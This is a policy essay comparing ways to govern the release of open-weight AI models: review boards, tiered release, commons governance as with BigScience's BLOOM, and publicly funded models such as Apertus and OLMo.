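| Question | Review board | Tiered release | Commons | Public developer |
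| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who sits on it? | Academics, civil society and developers | Government testers and outside specialists | The model's contributors | Managers and researchers at a public institution |
| Whom does it answer to? | The public, through published decisions | Governments | Its own members | Its funders, and through them voters |
| What does it know? | What the developer tells it | The developer's results and its own | Nearly everything about its own model | Everything about its own model |
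| Can it bind a developer? | No | Only with a law behind it | Only itself | Only itself |
| How fast is it? | Weeks, if reviewers have time | Years to agree standards, perhaps days to apply them | Months | As fast as its managers |
| What about developers abroad? | They can ignore it | It needs an international agreement | They can join or ignore it | It can offer users an alternative |

### Review boards

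In *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* (2022), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues objected to each developer setting its own release policy. They argued that one developer's mistake could hurt everybody, and that developers who don't share what they learn will each discover the same harms separately. They proposed a review board for foundation models.

The board would consider outside researchers' requests for access to a model. The proposal does not cover public release. A researcher would submit two or three pages explaining the project, the access it needs and how to manage the risks. At least three board members, including one from the developer, would review the request. The board would then make a recommendation. The developer would make the final decision, but any rejection of the board's advice would be public.

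The board would work case by case because people find it easier to judge one researcher's request than to agree on a general policy. Norms would develop from many small decisions, as case law does. This method suits research access, since a developer that hosts the model can cut off a researcher who misuses it. It suits public release less well because there are few big releases to learn from and nobody can undo a bad one.

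#### One release, from start to finish

Suppose a Canadian company wants to publish a 500-billion-weight model that is very good at finding flaws in software. It could ask a board of this kind for advice, but it wouldn't have to. A company that expected the board to advise against publishing would probably not ask, so the board would tend to review the safer models.

The chair picks three reviewers: an engineer from the company, a security professor and a lawyer from a consumer group. The professor's laboratory gets free computing time from one of the company's competitors. The lawyer has no such ties but can't interpret the test results without the other two. Nobody on the panel works for a hospital or a town hall.

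In the first week the company sends its own results, which show that the model refuses 97% of requests to attack a computer. The professor points out that users can train the refusals away and asks how the model behaves after that. The company hasn't checked. The reviewers can't check either, because the weights take up 1,000 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and just loading them requires eight Nvidia H200 chips. They wait three weeks while the company runs the test.

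The altered model takes over a simulated company network in two of ten attempts, compared with one of ten for K3. The engineer calls this a small addition to what criminals can already download, while the professor calls the model twice as dangerous as K3. With only ten attempts each, the difference could easily be luck. The board has never agreed on a threshold, so the reviewers are arguing about the standard as well as the result. They finally recommend a three-month delay, during which software makers could use the model to fix their products.

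Four days later, a foreign developer that has no dealings with the board publishes a model of about the same strength. The Canadian company's investors ask why it hasn't released its own. The company publishes the weights with a polite note explaining why it disagreed with the board's recommendation, and the board publishes the recommendation.

The review did some good because the company ran a test it had skipped, and its customers, insurers and critics can read the result. Help from a public testing institute would have given the reviewers better information, and an agreed threshold would have shortened the argument, but neither would have made the company wait to release the model.

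A board has more power if it controls something that developers need. Liang and colleagues cite the precedent of Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review, which researchers there must complete before they can receive certain grants. A public computing centre could similarly require a review before anyone publishes a model trained on its chips. This would bind university projects, but not Meta or Alibaba, which have their own chips.

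### Tiered release

Under tiered release, the more dangerous a model is, the fewer people get it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from a Brussels think tank, proposes leaving most models open to everyone. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but was valuable to science, only approved researchers could download it, much as UK Biobank gives approved researchers access to health data. Others could run experiments with the model in a sandbox, a closed environment that doesn't give them the weights. If no form of release was safe, nobody outside the developer would get the model.

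Approved downloads look like the weakest tier. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved, and someone leaked them about a week later, according to Seger and colleagues. A sandbox would protect a dangerous model better, but researchers would depend on whoever runs it, as they do with other forms of structured access.

#### Who would set the thresholds?

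Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to lead on the thresholds, with a permanent role for specialists in fields such as biology. The body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons already has a scientific advisory board of this kind.

But specialists don't always agree. In 2025, two American organisations, the National Academies of Sciences and RAND, each reported on whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. Both concluded that the person would still need a lot of expertise. The National Academies looked mainly at specialised tools for designing proteins and were fairly calm about the risk. RAND, a research organisation, looked at general language models and warned that they were quickly approaching expert level. An institute that relied on the National Academies might just keep watching, while one that relied on RAND might start holding models back.

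Setting a threshold also means judging how much danger to accept in return for a useful tool, and biologists have no special authority to make that judgement. For questions like this, Seger and colleagues describe a panel chosen by lot to resemble the population, which hears from experts before making recommendations. Open consultations are easier to run, but participants choose themselves and can't claim to speak for everyone else. A panel chosen by lot would need months, so it would be too slow to examine each new model. But it could decide how much risk is acceptable, and the institutes could apply its answer to each release.

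Özcan and colleagues also suggest pairing the institutes with intelligence agencies, which know more about real attackers. The institutes would turn secret findings into public guidance. The institutes would probably make better decisions this way, but outsiders, including the public and any developer whose model failed, couldn't check the reasons for them.

#### Enforcement and speed

Formal international standards take far too long to develop for models that are out of date within a year, so Özcan and colleagues propose that the institutes start with interim standards. Testing itself can be quick. The examination of K3, for example, took a week.

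The tiers are advisory until someone enforces them. One company can release a model that another would consider too dangerous to release, and Özcan and colleagues regard this as the central fault of the voluntary system. A law would fix this within one country. Across borders, they rely on the international network of safety institutes, whose members have different priorities. Britain's institute concentrates on the most capable models, while Singapore's appears more interested in particular applications.

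### Commons governance

Ostrom found that herders who share a pasture can keep it going for centuries if they make their own rules. Economists used to argue that the herders would ruin it, because each gains from adding another animal and everyone bears the cost, but Ostrom found that this happens where anyone may graze and there are no rules. Garrido-Merchán applies this distinction to AI, comparing an ordinary open-weight model to the pasture without rules because anyone can take the model and its users have no part in governing it. If the model were a commons, the people who build and depend on it would set its rules.

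The comparison isn't exact, because copying a model doesn't use it up. But the work and computing power that go into maintaining it and building the next one can run out.

#### How BigScience built BLOOM

The best test so far is BigScience, the project behind the language model BLOOM. It began with conversations between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and two managers of French public computing. They wanted to use Jean Zay, a state-owned supercomputer with nearly 2,700 graphics chips, to train a large model outside the big companies. BLOOM came out in July 2022 with 176 billion weights and could write in 46 languages. Training cost the equivalent of $2–5 million in cloud computing, according to the model's documentation.

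*BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022) describes the project from the inside. More than 1,200 people registered, and the project could trace contributions to its published results from 365 of them. Contributors lived in 38 countries and organised themselves into 30 working groups, on subjects from engineering to law. Before acting on a decision, a group was supposed to address every concern raised by people who were directly affected or had relevant expertise.

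The members also wrote an ethical charter through video calls and comments on shared documents. They adopted the final version through a questionnaire so people without time for long ethical debates could take part.

#### How the contributors chose a licence

*Social Context of LLMs* (Jernite, Talat and colleagues, 2022) explains how the project settled BLOOM's terms. Participants first considered banning commercial use. They dropped the idea because they couldn't define commercial use clearly, and because making money often has little to do with causing harm. For example, a private clinic may use a model carefully, and a harassment campaign may earn nothing. MiniMax later had the same trouble defining commercial use in its licence for M2.7.

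The participants instead wrote a Responsible AI License, which allows commercial use but forbids particular applications. They drew on members' opinions, scientific evidence and the EU's draft AI Act. Among other things, the licence bans using BLOOM to give medical advice or to decide asylum cases. Anyone who shares a derivative model must apply the same bans to it.

BLOOM is probably the clearest case of a large group, rather than a few executives, choosing the terms of a major release. But the licence the group chose does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source.

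#### The limits of contributor control

BigScience's members had more say over how to release BLOOM than over whether to release it. *BLOOM* (2022), the project's paper, describes the public release of a language model as the project's goal, and the original request for computing time had already stressed openness. Someone who thought large models should stay private therefore had little reason to join.

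Contributors in most other projects have even less influence. Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects for *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*. They found that a small, selected group usually does the early work and that wider participation comes after release, so most volunteers join after others have decided to release the model.

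The people who build a model also aren't the same as the people it affects. BigScience tried hard to recruit beyond the usual laboratories, but the largest group of contributors lived in the United States. Only 24 members answered a survey, most of them from computer science, and some complained about the dominance of English. A village clinic that wanted to use BLOOM to help explain test results would be forbidden to do so. That ban may well have been wise for a 2022 model, but neither the clinic nor its patients had any part in the decision.

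Consensus was slow, and BigScience had a fixed slot on the supercomputer. When the project needed a decision by a certain date, Hugging Face often provided the staff to get it done, and two of its employees managed the project. Akiki and colleagues doubt that BigScience would have achieved what it did without this help. The company therefore had a good deal of influence over a project that was supposed to govern itself.

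Enforcement is even weaker. BigScience never became a legal entity, partly because setting one up would have taken too long, so it couldn't employ people or sue anyone in its own name. Garrido-Merchán finds that AI commons generally lack penalties milder than exclusion, and even exclusion can't stop someone who already has the weights from using them. Larger organisations also struggle to enforce their terms. Meta's licence forbade military use of Llama, but Chinese researchers reportedly adapted it for military purposes.

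BigScience also had no settled way to produce a successor. It depended on somebody else's supercomputer and would have had to request time on it again. Its members kept collaborating after July 2022, but less intensely, according to *Towards Openness Beyond Open Access* (2023). Some moved to follow-up projects such as BigCode, which builds models for programming.

### Publicly funded models

Publicly funded developers can avoid some of these problems because they have permanent staff and regular access to chips. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments should pay for running and improving open models as well as training them. It compares today's open models to a library whose books are free but so numerous that readers must hire a private guide to find anything. Users of a large open model similarly depend on the company that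 owns the chips needed to run it.

Two of the writers belong to the Public AI Network, which campaigns for this approach. They want accountable institutions, such as universities and national laboratories, to maintain and host models. They also want private companies to commit to openness and safety, either voluntarily or because the law requires it.

The Swiss model Apertus and the American model OLMo are the best-known attempts to build fully open models outside the big companies.

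| | Apertus | OLMo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | The universities EPFL and ETH Zurich, with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre | Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle |
| Funding | Swiss public institutions, including a grant of computing time | Money from Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen, and since 2025 also the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia |
| Who decided on release | The institutions that built it | Ai2 |
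| Large model | 70 billion weights | 32 billion weights (Olmo 3, November 2025) |
| Rough cost of training it | $9 million for the main run | $2.75 million |
| Downloads | More than four million in the first year | 29,000 a month for one 7-billion-weight version, in May 2025 |

#### Funding and cost

The technical report *Apertus* (2025) acknowledges a grant of computing time on Alps, Switzerland's national supercomputer. Swisscom, a telephone company majority-owned by the Swiss state, is a strategic partner. OLMo is a less public project. Its developer, Ai2, relied mainly on private money until August 2025, when the National Science Foundation and Nvidia together committed $152 million to a programme that Ai2 leads.

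Neither model cost much by industry standards. The larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which took roughly 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10^24, calculations. A chip that manages 4 × 10^14 calculations a second would need 4.4 million hours, which would cost about $9 million at $2 an hour. Ai2 reported that Olmo 3 took about 56 days on 1,024 chips, or $2.75 million at the same hourly price. The full costs were surely higher, as with IBM's Granite, because these estimates leave out salaries, data and failed experiments.

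#### Who decided to publish

The institutions themselves decided to release these models, and openness was the reason for building them. Swiss citizens didn't vote on Apertus, though they vote on national questions several times a year. They can complain to the parliament that funds the universities, while Moonshot's users have no similar option. Ai2 answers to its board and donors, so the American public has hardly more influence over OLMo than over Muse Glimmer.

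Outsiders do get far more information. On its *Apertus* page, the Swiss AI Initiative promises documented and reproducible training data, code and methods along with the weights. Anyone who distrusts the developers can check these for omissions.

Neither institution has yet faced a hard release decision. Apertus was trained with fewer than the 10^25 calculations at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and Olmo 3 with fewer still. The decision to publish them was therefore easy, and it is weak evidence of how a public laboratory would handle a model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3. Shareholders wouldn't press the laboratory's managers to publish such a model, but a minister who wanted the country to look advanced might.

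#### How the models compare

The Swiss AI Initiative calls Apertus competitive with leading open models of the same size. That comparison excludes much larger open models such as Kimi K3, which has 40 times as many weights as the larger Apertus model. Ibrahim (2026) reports in *Swiss AI model Apertus one year on* that Apertus has found real uses but that weaknesses on key tasks still limit its competitiveness. Version 1.5 has since improved its reasoning and enabled it to take in more than text.

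Ai2 said in November 2025 that Olmo 3 came close to Alibaba's Qwen3 model of the same size after training on about a sixth as much text. That was a good result for a small budget, but Alibaba has since published much stronger models. Neither Apertus nor Olmo competes with K3, let alone with the best closed models.

Far fewer people use OLMo than its commercial rivals. Tan and colleagues compare its 29,000 monthly downloads with six million for a Llama model of about the same size. Being more open evidently wasn't enough to attract users. Download counts are a rough measure, but their imprecision is unlikely to explain a gap of 200 to one.

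### Can public bodies matter without leading?

Critics object that public bodies lack the money and skill to compete at the frontier. Universities can't match the salaries that companies pay researchers, and public technology projects have a reputation for running late. Companies may also capture these projects, for instance by steering public money towards their own products.

Tan and colleagues reply that public institutions have produced GPS, the internet and the Hubble Space Telescope. Hubble is an odd choice, since it launched seven years late with a faulty mirror that astronauts had to correct. It was still worth having, but a publicly built AI model would face a better rival every few months. More practically, they also suggest that several countries share the work, as European countries did to build Airbus.

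Public models can provide a minimum level of access that remains if companies close their models, change their terms or ignore a group of users. They only have to be good enough for ordinary work, such as summarising a letter from the tax office, so they cost far less than a leading model.

Few companies would train a model for Romansh, which has 60,000 speakers, nearly all of whom also speak German. In October 2026 the Swiss media site persoenlich.com reported, in *Lia Rumantscha*, that Apertus had become much better at translating into the language. Lia Rumantscha, the umbrella organisation for Romansh speakers, says its own translation system contributed to the improvement. The people who needed the model helped to improve it, which is closer to taking part in the decision than downloading a finished model.

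Public developers can also get help collecting feedback. A company that hosts its own model learns from millions of conversations, but as Tan and colleagues point out, the feedback on an open model is scattered among many hosts. Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) ("Swiss AI Apertus and Proton's AI assistant Lumo join forces") describes a partial solution in which Proton, a Swiss company known for private email, will give the Apertus researchers feedback that users of its assistant volunteer.

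A country might pay to keep a team able to train models so that it has something to fall back on, much as it might keep a public broadcaster when there are plenty of private channels. Alibaba already gives away Qwen3.8-27B under a permissive licence, and a national computing centre could host that model for everyone now at a fraction of the cost of training its own. For many purposes this would be the sensible choice, but Alibaba may not publish its next model.

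The basic model offered to the public also has to keep improving. People who could use K3 last year won't be satisfied with a model from 2025, so a single grant buys only a year or two of useful access. Governments would have to fund regular new versions and the chips to run them, which is harder to defend in a budget than one high-profile launch.

A floor protects people mainly when companies publish too little, and does nothing about a company that publishes too much. If a developer released a model that could shut down hospitals, a Swiss university's harmless model would not make those hospitals any safer.
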